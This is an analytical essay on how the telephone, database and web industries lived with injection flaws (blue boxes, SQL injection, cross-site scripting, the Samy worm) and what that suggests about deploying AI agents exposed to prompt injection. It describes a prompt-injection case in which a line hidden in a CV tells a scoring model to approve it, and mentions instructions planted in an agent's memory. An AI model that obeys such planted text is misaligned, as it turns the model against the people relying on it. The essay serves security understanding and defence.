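# Historical precedents for accepting injection vulnerabilities in exchange for usefulness

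## What injection vulnerabilities are and how to date their containment

An injection vulnerability is a flaw that makes a computer system carry out an outsider's content as an instruction. The outsider may type that content into a web form, attach it to an email or hide it in a document. Several times since the 1990s, the software industry has shipped a useful feature with such a flaw and repaired the design only years later. It did this with websites that query databases, web pages that run scripts, email attachments and macros (small programs inside Office documents). AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor, now have a similar weakness. Companies are deploying them before anyone has a complete defence. Whether the earlier cases are a good precedent for that choice depends on how long each flaw took to contain and what finally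 contained it.

### Data and instructions in one channel

Instructions tell a system what to do, and data is the material it works on. For example, the surname on an order form is data, and the command that looks up the customer's orders is an instruction. Whether text is treated as an instruction or as data depends on how the system handles it, not on the characters themselves. An injection vulnerability arises when the two arrive mixed and the system has no reliable way to keep them apart.

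In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's program that asks a language model to score job applications. The program puts its instruction and the candidate's CV into a single block of text. A candidate can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that data as an instruction.

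The attacks in this family differ mainly in where the mixing happens. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a field such as a search box, and the website passes them to its database, which runs them. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants a script in a web page, and other visitors' browsers run it as though the site's owner had written it. In an attachment attack, an emailed file contains a program that runs when the recipient opens the file. Macro malware is a harmful macro inside an Office document. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content the model reads while working, as in the CV.

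Attachments and macros stretch the definition a little, since the recipient usually has to open something. But the recipient expects a document and gets a program that runs with the recipient's authority.

### The telephone network

The pattern is older than the web. Schneier's 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* uses the American long-distance telephone network as the model example. In the decades after the Second World War, AT&T's switching offices sent each other commands as audible tones over the same circuits that carried callers' voices. A 2,600-hertz tone marked a line as idle, and pairs of six other tones represented the digits of the phone number.

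Anyone who could produce the tones could therefore give the commands. *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990) describes how callers did this. A caller dialled a free or very cheap number, then played the 2,600-cycle tone down the line. Equipment at the far end treated the call as over and waited for a new one, but the caller's local office had received no signal to end the call, so it kept the line open. The caller could then send the tones for any number in the country, while the billing record showed only the original call. The device that made the tones was called a "blue box", though a whistle from a cereal packet could also produce the 2,600-cycle tone.

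Schneier recounts that AT&T could change some of the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret. Secrecy would have come late, since a box maker interviewed in *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971) had already found the frequencies in a technical journal in an engineering library and built a working box in about twelve hours. Phone companies also put frequency filters on customers' lines, according to digitalforensics.ch, and hunted for offenders. Kleinfield's *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system* reported that by 1978 machinery was scanning much of the network for suspicious calls but had trouble catching people who used pay phones and kept their calls short.

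These measures were filters in a broad sense, because each one blocked or caught known examples of the attack but left the weakness in place. A structural fix is a change to a product's design or default settings that removes a whole class of attack. The telephone network's structural fix was to send commands over a separate channel that callers could not reach, so whistling at any pitch no longer had any effect. Parameterised queries are a structural fix for SQL injection because they set the database command before the data arrives.

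AT&T put its version, Common Channel Interoffice Signaling, into service between Madison and Chicago in May 1976. A companion article to Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, traces the idea to a trial that began in 1922 on 240 lines between New York and Philadelphia. The company standardised that system in 1924, before tone signalling became the norm, but few routes had enough lines to justify the expense, and the mechanical parts were costly to maintain. Flory adds that AT&T rejected common-channel signalling again in the 1950s as too costly and difficult.

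AT&T fixed the vulnerability as part of an upgrade it wanted mostly for reasons other than fraud. Writing in the company's own technical journal, Ritchie and Menard list the signalling tones' limitations as slow speed, a small repertoire of signals, susceptibility to interference, and cost. They mention fraud in half a sentence, under interference. AT&T had known of these limitations for years but kept the tones because they suited its electromechanical switches, in which it had invested heavily. The electronic switches that came later needed faster signalling to be worthwhile. A call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, and the new system was expected to cut that to about two seconds once local offices had it too.

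### The confused deputy

An outsider's command gets in through a shared channel, and the damage it can do depends on the authority of whoever carries it out. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The customer has no right to the money, but the worker at the window can open the drawer. A worker who handed over the money would be a confused deputy. In computing, the term means a program that is misled into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

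The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user had no authority to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost.

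Hardy then considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in that directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, so the list of forbidden names would always need updating. New restrictions broke working programs, and new permissions opened security holes in programs that had been secure. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's structural fix was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write the debugging output using a token from the user, so it could not write that output to a file the user had no right to change.

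Tymshare's broken programs are an example of utility cost, the useful work a system can no longer do once a defence is in place. This is separate from the money spent on the defence. AT&T's new signalling needed heavy investment, yet customers lost almost nothing they valued and gained faster calls. Tymshare's extra rules were cheap to write but kept interfering with people's work. The price of a fix is therefore little guide to how readily users will accept it, because they will be tempted to switch off a defence with a high utility cost.

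### Five dates

"How long did it take to fix?" has no single answer until someone says what starts the clock and what stops it. Five dates make the cases comparable:

- First public description: a publication from which outsiders could learn of the weakness.
- First mass harm: attacks on a scale that affects many victims or causes substantial losses. A lone demonstration does not count.
- Structural fix available: a working version that the people running the affected systems could adopt.
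- Fix on by default or in common use: ordinary users get the protection without having to ask for it.
- Measured decline: a fall in attacks, or in successful ones, counted the same way before and after.

The telephone case shows how much room these definitions still leave.

| Date | Early candidate | Late candidate |
|---|---|---|
| First public description | 1949, a technical paper on the tone system | 1971, a magazine article on the fraud |
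| First mass harm | Early 1960s, when AT&T's test equipment found illegal calling widespread | 1977, a record year for toll fraud |
| Structural fix available | 1924, for a few large routes | 1976, for the modern network |
| Common use | 1981, a forecast for much of the country | 1985, a plan for about 80% of lines between long-distance offices |
| Measured decline | Not established | Not established |

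The historian Phil Lapsley lists the 1949 paper in Exploding the Phone's *Some Historical Documents* as the earliest document he knows of that publicly described the tones. The paper described a feature. Whether it also described a vulnerability is arguable, though an engineer who read it closely could have worked out the vulnerability. According to Gum and Oxford's *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in AT&T's magazine, the company found its first blue box in 1961, so some people had plainly worked it out by then.

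The most useful interval for judging a bargain between safety and usefulness runs from mass harm to common use of the fix, because people are losing money or data during that time. For the telephone network, that was roughly twenty years, from the early 1960s to the early 1980s, if the 1981 forecast was about right. Schneier's account, in which a later form of separate signalling became standard in the 1980s, fits that range. Other endpoints are defensible but give very different figures. The repair took five years if measured from the 1971 magazine article to the first modern link in 1976, and thirty-six if measured from the 1949 paper to the 1985 target, so someone could make the industry look quick or negligent by choosing the endpoints.

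The shorter interval from description to an available fix partly reflects how hard the engineering was, while the time from there to common use has more to do with money and habit.

People at the time could badly misjudge how much a fix would cost and how long it would take. The box maker in Rosenbaum's article predicted in 1971 that fixing the vulnerability would take AT&T "a few billion dollars and twenty years". But an international standards body had already approved the specification of a separate-channel system in 1968, and it was nearly identical to the one AT&T eventually used.

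The date of measured decline is the hardest to establish, and not only for telephones. AT&T put its 1977 losses from all toll fraud at about $27 million, including false credit-card numbers and calls charged to strangers. Gum and Oxford put the provable losses from electronic devices at $1 million a year but conceded that the true total might be many times greater. Rosenbaum, in Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday!*, cites an estimate in an internal company memo of $50 million a year from phone hacking. These estimates differ so much that a change in counting could easily be mistaken for a change in crime. Better detection also raises the number of known cases even if the number of attacks is flat. All the dated loss figures come from before the new signalling was widespread, so they don't measure its effect.

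### Containment, eradication and displacement

A class of attack is contained when attacks of that kind have measurably declined and no longer succeed against ordinary, up-to-date systems. In the telephone case, there is good evidence that attacks no longer succeed against such systems, but their decline is only inferred.

Eradication is a much stricter standard than containment. Telephone World's *Wawina, MN Telephone Sounds* documents a Minnesota phone company with fewer than 40 customers, whose lines to the outside network still used the old tones until 15 June 2006. It was supposedly the last such system in the continental United States. An enthusiast could still use the blue-box trick on it that year, but only to reach numbers on the same local switch. By then the attack was a curiosity. Dating the end of the problem by the last vulnerable system would have put it some two decades too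 late. Old software lingers in much the same way.

Containing one attack does not necessarily reduce the total harm, because attackers may move to another route when one closes. This is called displacement, and telephone fraud had plenty of other routes. Kleinfield describes more than a hundred prisoners in a federal jail who ran up $100,000 in calls in late 1976 using bogus credit-card numbers and third-party billing, which separate signalling would not have prevented. In October 1992, toll fraud was still serious enough for the US telecommunications regulator to hold a hearing on it with carriers, equipment vendors, insurers and police (FCC, 1996). In the 1990s, the hacker magazine Phrack carried a statement blaming a few dozen people for cracking the access codes of office switchboards and passing them on to others who sold calls. This doesn't prove that blue-box users changed methods,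 since different people may have committed these other frauds. But a fall in one class of attack and a fall in overall losses need separate evidence.

### What it means to accept a vulnerability

A vendor or customer accepts a vulnerability when it knows of the weakness and ships or deploys the product anyway, because the feature is worth more to it than the expected harm. AT&T's rejection of separate signalling in the 1950s may not count as acceptance, because the first blue box turned up only in 1961 and the decision may have been simply about cost. The case for acceptance is much stronger from the early 1960s, when the company was measuring the fraud and prosecuting offenders but kept using the signalling tones.

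On AT&T's own figures, that was a reasonable trade. Losses of $27 million in 1977 came to about 0.15% of $18 billion in long-distance revenue, and the tones made automatic long-distance dialling possible. The company feared that losses would run to hundreds of millions if it stopped policing the fraud. In 1978 a phone hacker told the company's magazine that AT&T already had equipment that could defeat 95 to 98% of blue boxes for less than it spent on security staff. That is an interested party's guess, but it suggests that a company can keep accepting a vulnerability after its reasons for doing so no longer hold.

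The vulnerability of AI agents is already public knowledge. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, wrote that no agentic system was secure against prompt injection and that most developers were pretending the problem did not exist. David C, who doubts that language models can ever have a firm boundary between data and instructions, advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk. An organisation that still deploys an agent after following this advice has accepted the vulnerability in the full sense, not just been exposed to it without considering the risk.

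Unlike most software customers, AT&T also owned the network, took the first loss from each stolen call, and could order the repair itself, even if paying callers eventually covered the cost. A business that installs someone else's database software, word processor or AI agent may suffer the harm while the vendor controls the design.

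## SQL injection and the slow spread of a complete fix

Parameterised queries are an unusually good fix for SQL injection. They remove the flaw almost completely without taking away anything users value. Several database products already supported them when the first public description of the attack appeared in 1998, but they still took more than fifteen years to become routine in new websites. In 2023, criminals used a SQL injection flaw to steal data from thousands of organisations.

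### How an apostrophe breaks a query

Most business software sends commands to its database in a language called SQL. Suppose a company's website has a staff directory with a box for a surname. When a visitor types "Smith", the site's program has to turn that into a database command. The easy way is to join pieces of text. The program takes a half-finished command, adds whatever the visitor typed and closes the quotation marks:

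`SELECT * FROM EMPLOYEE_TABLE WHERE LASTNAME = 'Smith'`

The database fetches every row of the employee table in which the surname is Smith. The quotation marks mark where the name starts and stops. The next visitor looks up O'Brien:

`SELECT * FROM EMPLOYEE_TABLE WHERE LASTNAME = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It therefore reads the name as "O" and the remaining letters as part of the command. Those letters are not valid SQL, so the search fails with an error.

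Here the database treats part of the visitor's text as an instruction, even though nobody is attacking it. An attacker can put valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the database will run it. The website is then a confused deputy. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) pointed out that the attacker needs no database password, since the site's developer has already supplied one. The command also passes through any firewall that allows the site's normal queries.

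One remedy is escaping, which means rewriting special characters so that a program reads them as plain text. In SQL, a doubled apostrophe stands for an ordinary one, so the program can double every apostrophe before it builds the command. This works for O'Brien, but the programmer has to use the right rule everywhere. One of Microsoft's web page formats doubled apostrophes automatically, but rain.forest.puppy found that attackers could still get commands through it. In SQL, text goes inside quotation marks but numbers don't, so an attacker could enter a command in a box meant for a phone number without needing an apostrophe. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes this kind of cleaning as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

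### The same request as a parameterised query

IBM's *Creating and using PreparedStatements*, a page of programming documentation, has the same surname lookup as a parameterised query:

`SELECT * FROM EMPLOYEE_TABLE WHERE LASTNAME = ?`

The request then goes through four steps:

1. The program sends the command with a question mark where the surname belongs. Nothing the visitor typed is in it.
2. The database works out what the command means and compiles it. It now has a fixed plan, which is to search one table and compare one column with a value that will arrive later.
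3. The program sends the surname on its own, as the value for the question mark.
4. The database compares that value with the stored surnames and returns the matches.

Quotation marks matter to the database only in the second step, when it works out where each part of the command begins and ends. The name O'Brien arrives after that step, so its apostrophe is just another character to compare. If a visitor typed an entire SQL command into the box, the database would search for an employee with that surname and find nobody. This is the same kind of separation as AT&T's separate signalling channel, and researchers have since tried to build something similar for AI agents.

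The fix has one gap. *Statement Parameters*, a page from an old Microsoft manual, notes that parameters are legal only in certain parts of a command. They can stand for values, but not for the list of columns to return, for example. A site that lets visitors choose which column to sort by can't use a parameter for the column's name either, because the name is part of the command. The programmer has to check the visitor's choice against a fixed list of allowed names, and some forget. In February 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE recorded a critical SQL injection flaw in the sorting clause of queries in FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program.

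### The fix came before the attack

Programmers had parameterised queries at least six years before the first public description of SQL injection. *The Life and Times of ODBC* (Griffin, 2012) dates the release of ODBC, a standard way for programs to reach different databases, to September 1992. Microsoft's *SQLPrepare Function* lists the function for preparing a command in advance as part of ODBC's first version. According to *SQLPrepare (ODBC 1.0, Core)*, a program could put question marks in the command in place of values, then send the values separately with an identifier for the prepared command. JDBC gave Java programmers the same facility. Hamilton and Cattell published its specification, *JDBC*, in January 1997.

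The manuals recommended parameters for convenience and speed. *Statement Parameters* calls them the best solution because building commands from text is complicated, converting numbers to text and back wastes effort, and long values may not fit in a command. It doesn't mention attackers. Hamilton and Cattell included a chapter on security, but it covered small Java programs downloaded from the web that might reach databases they should not. JDBC also let programmers send any string to the database, so they could either join strings or use parameters, and a test with the name Smith would give the same result either way.

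MySQL, a free database popular with small sites, introduced prepared statements only in 2004, according to CISA and the FBI. Sites that used it could not adopt the structural fix until about five and a half years after the attack was described.

That description appeared on 25 December 1998 in the hacker magazine Phrack. eWeek (2009) reported that it was believed to be the first publicised mention of SQL injection. Jeff Forristal, later a security executive, wrote it under the name rain.forest.puppy. He explained that Microsoft's SQL Server accepted several commands in one request, so a visitor could add a second command to the one the site intended. A colleague reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. Microsoft considered running commands in batches a feature and blamed the way websites put their commands together. That position was technically defensible, but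 it left every website to find and fix the mistake for itself.

The article also contained the remedy, a few paragraphs after the attack. rain.forest.puppy suggested escaping apostrophes and checking that numbers were really numbers, but described as "best of all" the structural fix of keeping visitors' input out of raw SQL and passing it as parameters to procedures stored on the database server.

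Few people had an urgent reason to act on the warning. In *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (Kerner, 2013), Forristal recalls that few websites in the late 1990s ran on full SQL Server databases and that many used the simpler Microsoft Access. The web's dependence on databases grew after the warning, so programmers built most of the vulnerable sites after the danger was public.

### Early penalties

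Regulators acted on SQL injection well before the mass attacks. In June 2003, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading claims by businesses, announced a settlement with the clothing company Guess. According to the FTC, Guess's online shop had been vulnerable to SQL injection since at least October 2000, and in February 2002 a visitor used the flaw to read customers' credit card numbers. The site had assured customers that it kept their details encrypted at all times.

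The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2003) sets out the terms of its settlement with Guess. Guess had to maintain a written security programme, put particular employees in charge of it and test its safeguards. An independent professional had to certify the programme within a year and then every two years. The order was to run for 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation could cost Guess up to $11,000. Guess admitted no breach of the law and paid no fine. The order required reasonable safeguards but let the company choose the techniques, so Guess did not have to use parameterised queries.

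The FTC brought a similar case against the pet-supplies retailer Petco in 2004, alleging that it had left out "simple, readily available defenses" that would have blocked the attack. A later case against the clothing retailer Life Is Good followed the same pattern. eWeek's *FTC Wags Finger at Retail Site for Weak Data Security* described the punishment as paying for an outside audit every other year for 20 years, and observed that much of the problem would probably have stayed hidden if a thief had not broken in.

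These cases established that a well-known flaw with an inexpensive fix could lead to legal action. But the FTC charged the retailers with deception, so each case depended on what the company had promised its customers, and the agency acted against one retailer at a time, after a theft. A programmer starting a new website in 2004 would have felt this pressure only if they followed consumer-protection news.

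The payment-card companies could reach far more businesses, because online shops depend on card payments. Their joint security standard, PCI DSS, appeared in December 2004 and told developers to guard against injection flaws, with SQL injection as an example. A 2006 revision added a rule for websites, which became compulsory on 30 June 2008. A business could meet it by having specialists review its code or by installing a firewall that inspects web requests. Because the firewall only filters requests, a shop could satisfy the 2006 rule without fixing any of its vulnerable queries.

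### The mass attacks of 2008

For almost ten years after the Phrack article, an attacker usually had to study each website before breaking in. Automation then made this unnecessary. Virus Bulletin's *SQL attack hacks wide range of sites* (2008) dates one wave of attacks to 28 December 2007 and cites reports of as many as 100,000 compromised sites. A larger wave followed in April 2008. Its victims included websites of the United Nations and the UK government, according to Virus Bulletin's *Mass attack infects over half a million web pages* (2008).

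The attackers' program needed no knowledge of a particular site. *Mass SQL Injection* (Patrik, 2008), written for the security company F-Secure, explains that the program looked for web addresses containing a changing value, such as an article number, and submitted its command there. If the site was vulnerable, the command went through every text field in the database and added a link to a hostile script. When people visited the site, their browsers loaded the script, which tried to exploit several known flaws in Windows software to install a program aimed at online gamers.

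The attackers therefore no longer cared what was in the database. A small club's website with nothing worth stealing was still a useful target, because they could infect its visitors' computers. Tom Cross of IBM's X-Force security research group told eWeek that criminals had only recently worked out how to make money from SQL injection on a broad scale. X-Force saw about 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009. These figures count attempts seen by one company, but small changes in counting can't explain a 120-fold rise.

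Accounts of 2008 often give a figure of half a million websites, which should be treated with care. Patrik reported a Google search that found more than 510,000 modified pages, but one site can have thousands of pages. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Hundreds of thousands of SQL injections* (2008) gives 226,000 results for its own search and 173,000 for one by The Register, and notes that these were not all separate websites. Better support for half a million sites comes from Breach Security's count for the whole of 2008, reported by Hines in *SQL Attacks* (2009), although Breach sold security equipment and had an interest in a large number. Even the low estimates for April amount to mass harm.

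No software company could end the attacks with an update, because they exploited mistakes in code that the sites' own programmers had written. The sites that Patrik saw all ran on Microsoft's web server and database, but the attack used no flaw in either product. Each owner had to find the mistakes in their own site's code. In *26th April 2008*, Willison (2008) warned that an application with "even a single SQL injection hole" was likely to be compromised, and that many had one. Some owners cleaned their databases without fixing the code. SANS Internet Storm Center mentions one whose site the attackers were reinfecting "every other day".

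Much of the advice to owners was still about filtering. Patrik told owners to sanitise everything they passed to the database, nearly ten years after Forristal had recommended parameters as the better option.

### How the fix became ordinary

Knowing about the fix had not been enough to end SQL injection. *SQL Injection*, a history of the flaw by Horner and Hyslip, describes the countermeasures as relatively simple compared with those for viruses, and cites an estimate that a successful attack could cost a company up to $196,000. On those figures, prevention was worth the money. But Cross told eWeek that many web developers thought first about giving users a good experience, and that even large, sophisticated organisations let vulnerabilities slip through. A query built by joining strings works for almost every visitor, so programmers see no sign of the danger in normal use.

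Web frameworks, which provide ready-made code for building sites, made this knowledge less necessary. To find all employees with a given surname, a programmer typically writes the request in the framework's own syntax, and the framework generates the SQL and passes the surname as a parameter. This protects even programmers who have never heard of SQL injection. SANS Internet Storm Center's *SQL injection*, written by a penetration tester, confirms that frameworks can in many cases block the attack automatically. The tester still wanted developers to understand the flaw, because their application might run on a server where the framework is misconfigured. Most frameworks also let programmers write raw SQL for unusual queries, which brings back the risk.

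Programming languages changed too. For years PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, offered a set of MySQL functions that did not support parameterised queries, and many tutorials taught them to beginners. PHP's developers marked the functions as obsolete in 2013 and removed them in version 7, released in December 2015. The replacements support parameters but also accept queries built by joining strings, so the removal encouraged programmers to adopt the fix but did not require it. Anyone moving an old site that used the removed functions to the new version still had to revisit its database code.

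David C puts the peak of SQL injection attacks at around 2010 and credits the later fall to better defaults and better approaches, after a decade of breaches. Other evidence roughly fits that date. X-Force's figures were still rising in 2009, although Cross said that the number of newly found SQL injection vulnerabilities had already fallen in the first half of that year. In April 2011, Bambenek's *LizaMoon Mass SQL-Injection Attack Infected at least 500k Websites* described another automated wave, new only in its scale, that had potentially reached more than a million sites. In 2015, Motherboard was still asking, in *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away*, why such a preventable attack lay behind some of the largest breaches. A hacker who had used it against the Wall Street Journal said the job took a few hours.

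| Date | SQL injection |
|---|---|
| First public description | December 1998 |
| First mass harm | December 2007 to April 2008 |
| Structural fix available | 1992 through ODBC; 2004 for MySQL |
| Common use | About 2015, judging by frameworks and PHP |
| Measured decline | After about 2010 on expert judgement; no consistent count |

About seven or eight years passed between mass harm from SQL injection and common use of the fix, compared with roughly twenty for the telephone network. Counting from the Phrack article instead gives about seventeen years. The date for common use, 2015, is an estimate, because frameworks spread gradually and nobody recorded when most new sites had the protection.

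The two delays also had different causes. AT&T had only one network to change but was waiting for new switches. Websites could adopt parameterised queries easily and with almost no loss of function, but hundreds of thousands of owners had to do it separately. Leaving a website vulnerable saved little more than the effort of learning a new habit and rewriting old code.

### The MOVEit breaches

Old code can contain SQL injection flaws for years after programmers have learned to avoid them. On 31 May 2023, Progress Software disclosed and patched a critical SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a product organisations use to exchange large or sensitive files. Clop, a criminal gang that steals data, was already exploiting the flaw, according to TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations*.

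The count of victims rose for months as organisations learned what they had lost. TechTarget reported that the security company Emsisoft had counted 2,095 organisations and about 62 million people. By March 2024 Emsisoft's count had reached 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). Most of those people had probably never heard of MOVEit. They had given their details to an employer, pension fund or other body that used it or hired a company that did.

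In response, CISA and the FBI released a joint alert on 25 March 2024. They asked senior executives at software companies to order a formal review of their code, and asked customers to find out whether their suppliers had done one. They wanted companies to make parameterised queries the default in their programmers' tools and to check new code for violations when it is submitted. They also noted that others had classed SQL injection as an "unforgivable" vulnerability since at least 2007. The alert had no legal force, but it put the responsibility on manufacturers, whereas the FTC's early cases had put it on the retailers that ran the vulnerable sites.

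### Rare in websites, persistent in products

David C wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites. Less than two years earlier, CISA and the FBI had called it a persistent class of defect in commercial software. Both can be right, because David C is describing how often the flaw appears across websites in general, while CISA and the FBI are describing products sold to many customers, where a single mistake can cause a disaster. One flawed product gave Clop access to thousands of organisations, yet it would barely affect the results of a survey of millions of websites.

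Those categories overlap. MOVEit Transfer is a commercial product that customers use through a web interface, so it is also a web application. But a company that buys it cannot easily inspect or rewrite its queries, and has to rely on the vendor to have done so.

The two best-known rankings of software weaknesses seem to show the same disagreement. Injection fell from third place to fifth in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), published by the web security non-profit OWASP. The non-profit MITRE ranks more narrowly defined weaknesses. SQL injection rose from third to second, behind cross-site scripting, in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which was still the current edition in September 2026.

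OWASP's fifth place is for a category of 38 weaknesses, including cross-site scripting, so it is not a rank for SQL injection itself. OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact, which agrees with David C. Contributors supplied test results for more than 2.8 million applications, and OWASP counted the share of applications with at least one instance of each weakness, so an application with 4,000 vulnerable queries counts the same as one with a single vulnerable query. Testers mostly report what automated tools can find, so OWASP fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners. Injection's fall from third to fifth is also weak evidence of progress, because two other categories moved above it while its order relative to the categories previously next to it stayed the same.

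MITRE bases its Top 25 list on public records of vulnerabilities in particular products. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) counts 39,080 records and reports that those for SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year. The total number of records also grew, and MITRE points to changes in scoring and in how records link to types of weakness, so the rise doesn't mean that programmers made 1,000 more mistakes. The count also goes up when researchers search harder or companies report more carefully, even if software is improving. A company's private website seldom gets such a record, so the list can neither confirm nor refute the claim that the flaw has become rare in websites.

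A high rank also doesn't mean frequent attacks. MITRE shows how many of the recorded flaws appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. SQL injection had four, while a related weakness, in which an outsider's text reaches the operating system as a command, had 20 but ranked ninth. Even the catalogue counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw like MOVEit's adds one to the total however many organisations it affects.

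On this evidence, SQL injection is only partly contained. Attacks on ordinary websites have very probably declined, and a new site on a well-configured framework is a poor target. But when Clop attacked MOVEit, even customers who had installed every available update still had an SQL injection flaw, more than thirty years after ODBC offered programmers a way to avoid such flaws.

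## Cross-site scripting and the web's need to mix content with code

A surname never needs to be a database command, so a website loses almost nothing by keeping the two apart. Web pages are harder because developers want text, formatting and programs on the same page, and many site owners also want visitors to add their own formatting. Cross-site scripting comes from that mixture. The first official warning about it appeared in February 2000, and a structural fix for one of its main forms was not available in every major browser until February 2026.

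### How a comment becomes a script

A web page reaches the browser as one text containing words to read, markup (tags in angle brackets that set headings, links and bold type) and scripts (programs that make menus open and maps move). *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, a technical note from the CERT Coordination Center, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the server generates the text and markup together and the browser interprets them.

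Suppose a recipe site publishes its readers' comments, and someone types this:

`<b>Delicious</b>`

If the site copies the comment into the page unchanged, the browser shows "Delicious" in bold. The browser has no way to distinguish a reader's tags from those of the site's owner. Bold type is harmless, but tags can also enclose scripts. An attacker can put a script in the comment, and the browser of everyone who opens the page will run it.

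The script then has the site's authority. Browsers normally stop a script from one site reading a visitor's data on another, which is why a news site can't read the email open in another tab. But a script inside the email site's own page can read the visitor's messages and send new ones in the visitor's name, so the browser has become a confused deputy. CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02* (2000) pointed out that encryption doesn't prevent this, because a secure connection carries the attacker's script along with everything else, without any warning.

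The script can get into the page in three ways:

- Stored: the attacker saves the script on the site, for example in a comment, and the site sends it to everyone who opens that page. Instructions planted in an AI agent's memory work in a similar way.
- Reflected: the attacker hides the script in a link to a genuine site. When the victim follows the link, the site copies part of the web address into its reply, perhaps in a line such as "No results for...", and the victim's browser runs it.
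- In-browser, or DOM-based: the site's own script takes text from somewhere an attacker can influence, such as the web address, and adds it to a page that has already loaded. The page can be harmless when it leaves the server.

The 2000 advisory was mainly about reflected scripts. Discussion sites had long guarded against harmful tags in messages from one member to another, but many sites had not considered that a visitor might unknowingly send such tags to themselves. Amit Klein described the form of cross-site scripting that happens in the browser in 2005.

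### The same text in different places

The basic remedy is the same as for the apostrophe in O'Brien. The site escapes the comment before putting it in the page, which turns the angle brackets into codes:

`&lt;b&gt;Delicious&lt;/b&gt;`

The browser then displays the brackets as ordinary characters. This is enough for text in a paragraph, but *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) shows why it fails elsewhere. Kern, a security engineer at Google, imagines a photo-sharing site where each member's profile has a name, a link to a blog and a free-form "about me" section.

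The name only needs escaping. The blog address goes into a link, where escaping can fail to stop an attack. An address that starts with "javascript:", for example, makes the browser run the rest as a program, and it can do this without the angle brackets that escaping would change. The site therefore has to check that the address starts with something harmless, such as "https".

The site may also put the name into a script that greets the member. The browser reads scripts by the rules of a programming language, in which a quotation mark can end the name and the text after it can run as a command. The site therefore has to escape the name by that language's rules. If it used the rule for paragraphs instead, it might greet Ms O'Brien as `O&#39;Brien`.

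The "about me" section is harder still, because members want colours, fonts and links there, and escaping would display their formatting code as text. The site needs a sanitiser, a program that keeps harmless markup and removes anything that could run. In Kern's example the programmers leave it out. The editing tool in the member's browser produces only safe markup, and the server's programmers may assume that this is enough. But an attacker can send text to the server without using the tool.

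A large site has hundreds or thousands of places where outside text can enter a page. The text may first pass through several programs and databases, and a reviewer has to trace it back through all of them to know whether it is safe. Kern reports that training and code review at Google reduced the number of flaws but never gave much confidence that none remained.

### What sites gained, and the Samy worm

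The advisory said that users would get the most protection by disabling scripts in their browsers, but that many would lose functions they needed. It left the full fix to website developers. The CERT Coordination Center had received no reports of attacks at that point, so users were weighing a certain loss of function against a possible attack.

Sites had good reasons to keep mixing content with code. User-written markup let members of social networks decorate their profiles, and let bloggers and sellers lay out pages without running their own websites. Third-party scripts let a small site add visitor counts, adverts, maps or login buttons by pasting in a few lines of code. Google's *Secure by Design* counts the easy mixing of code and data among the web's "original sins", but also says it made the web easy to adopt and helped it grow explosively.

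Browser makers could not ban scripts inside pages because many site owners had written scripts into their own pages. Browsers could not distinguish these from a script that had arrived in a comment. A browser that blocked them all would have broken the owners' sites, and its users would probably have switched to a browser that still displayed those sites.

MySpace, the most popular social network of the time, shows both the appeal and the danger of user-written markup. Members could use markup to design their own profiles. MySpace filtered out scripts, but Samy Kamkar, a 19-year-old member, found ways to write scripts that the filter missed and browsers still ran. Just after midnight on 4 October 2005, he released a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. When a member opened Kamkar's profile, the worm added Kamkar to that member's friends and wrote "Samy is my hero" on their profile.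 It also copied itself to that profile, from which it spread to the member's visitors.

After thirteen hours, Kamkar had more than 2,500 new friends and about 6,400 further requests, according to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*. MySpace had 32 million members and was the fourth most-visited site on the web. *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007), a WhiteHat Security paper, gives a final count of over one million profiles altered overnight. The number of altered profiles therefore rose about a hundredfold in the second half of the day, too fast for anyone to contain the worm by studying it and writing a new filter rule.

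The Samy worm was the first mass harm from cross-site scripting, measured by the number of people affected, though it did little damage to each of them. An attacker could have used the same vulnerability to read private messages.

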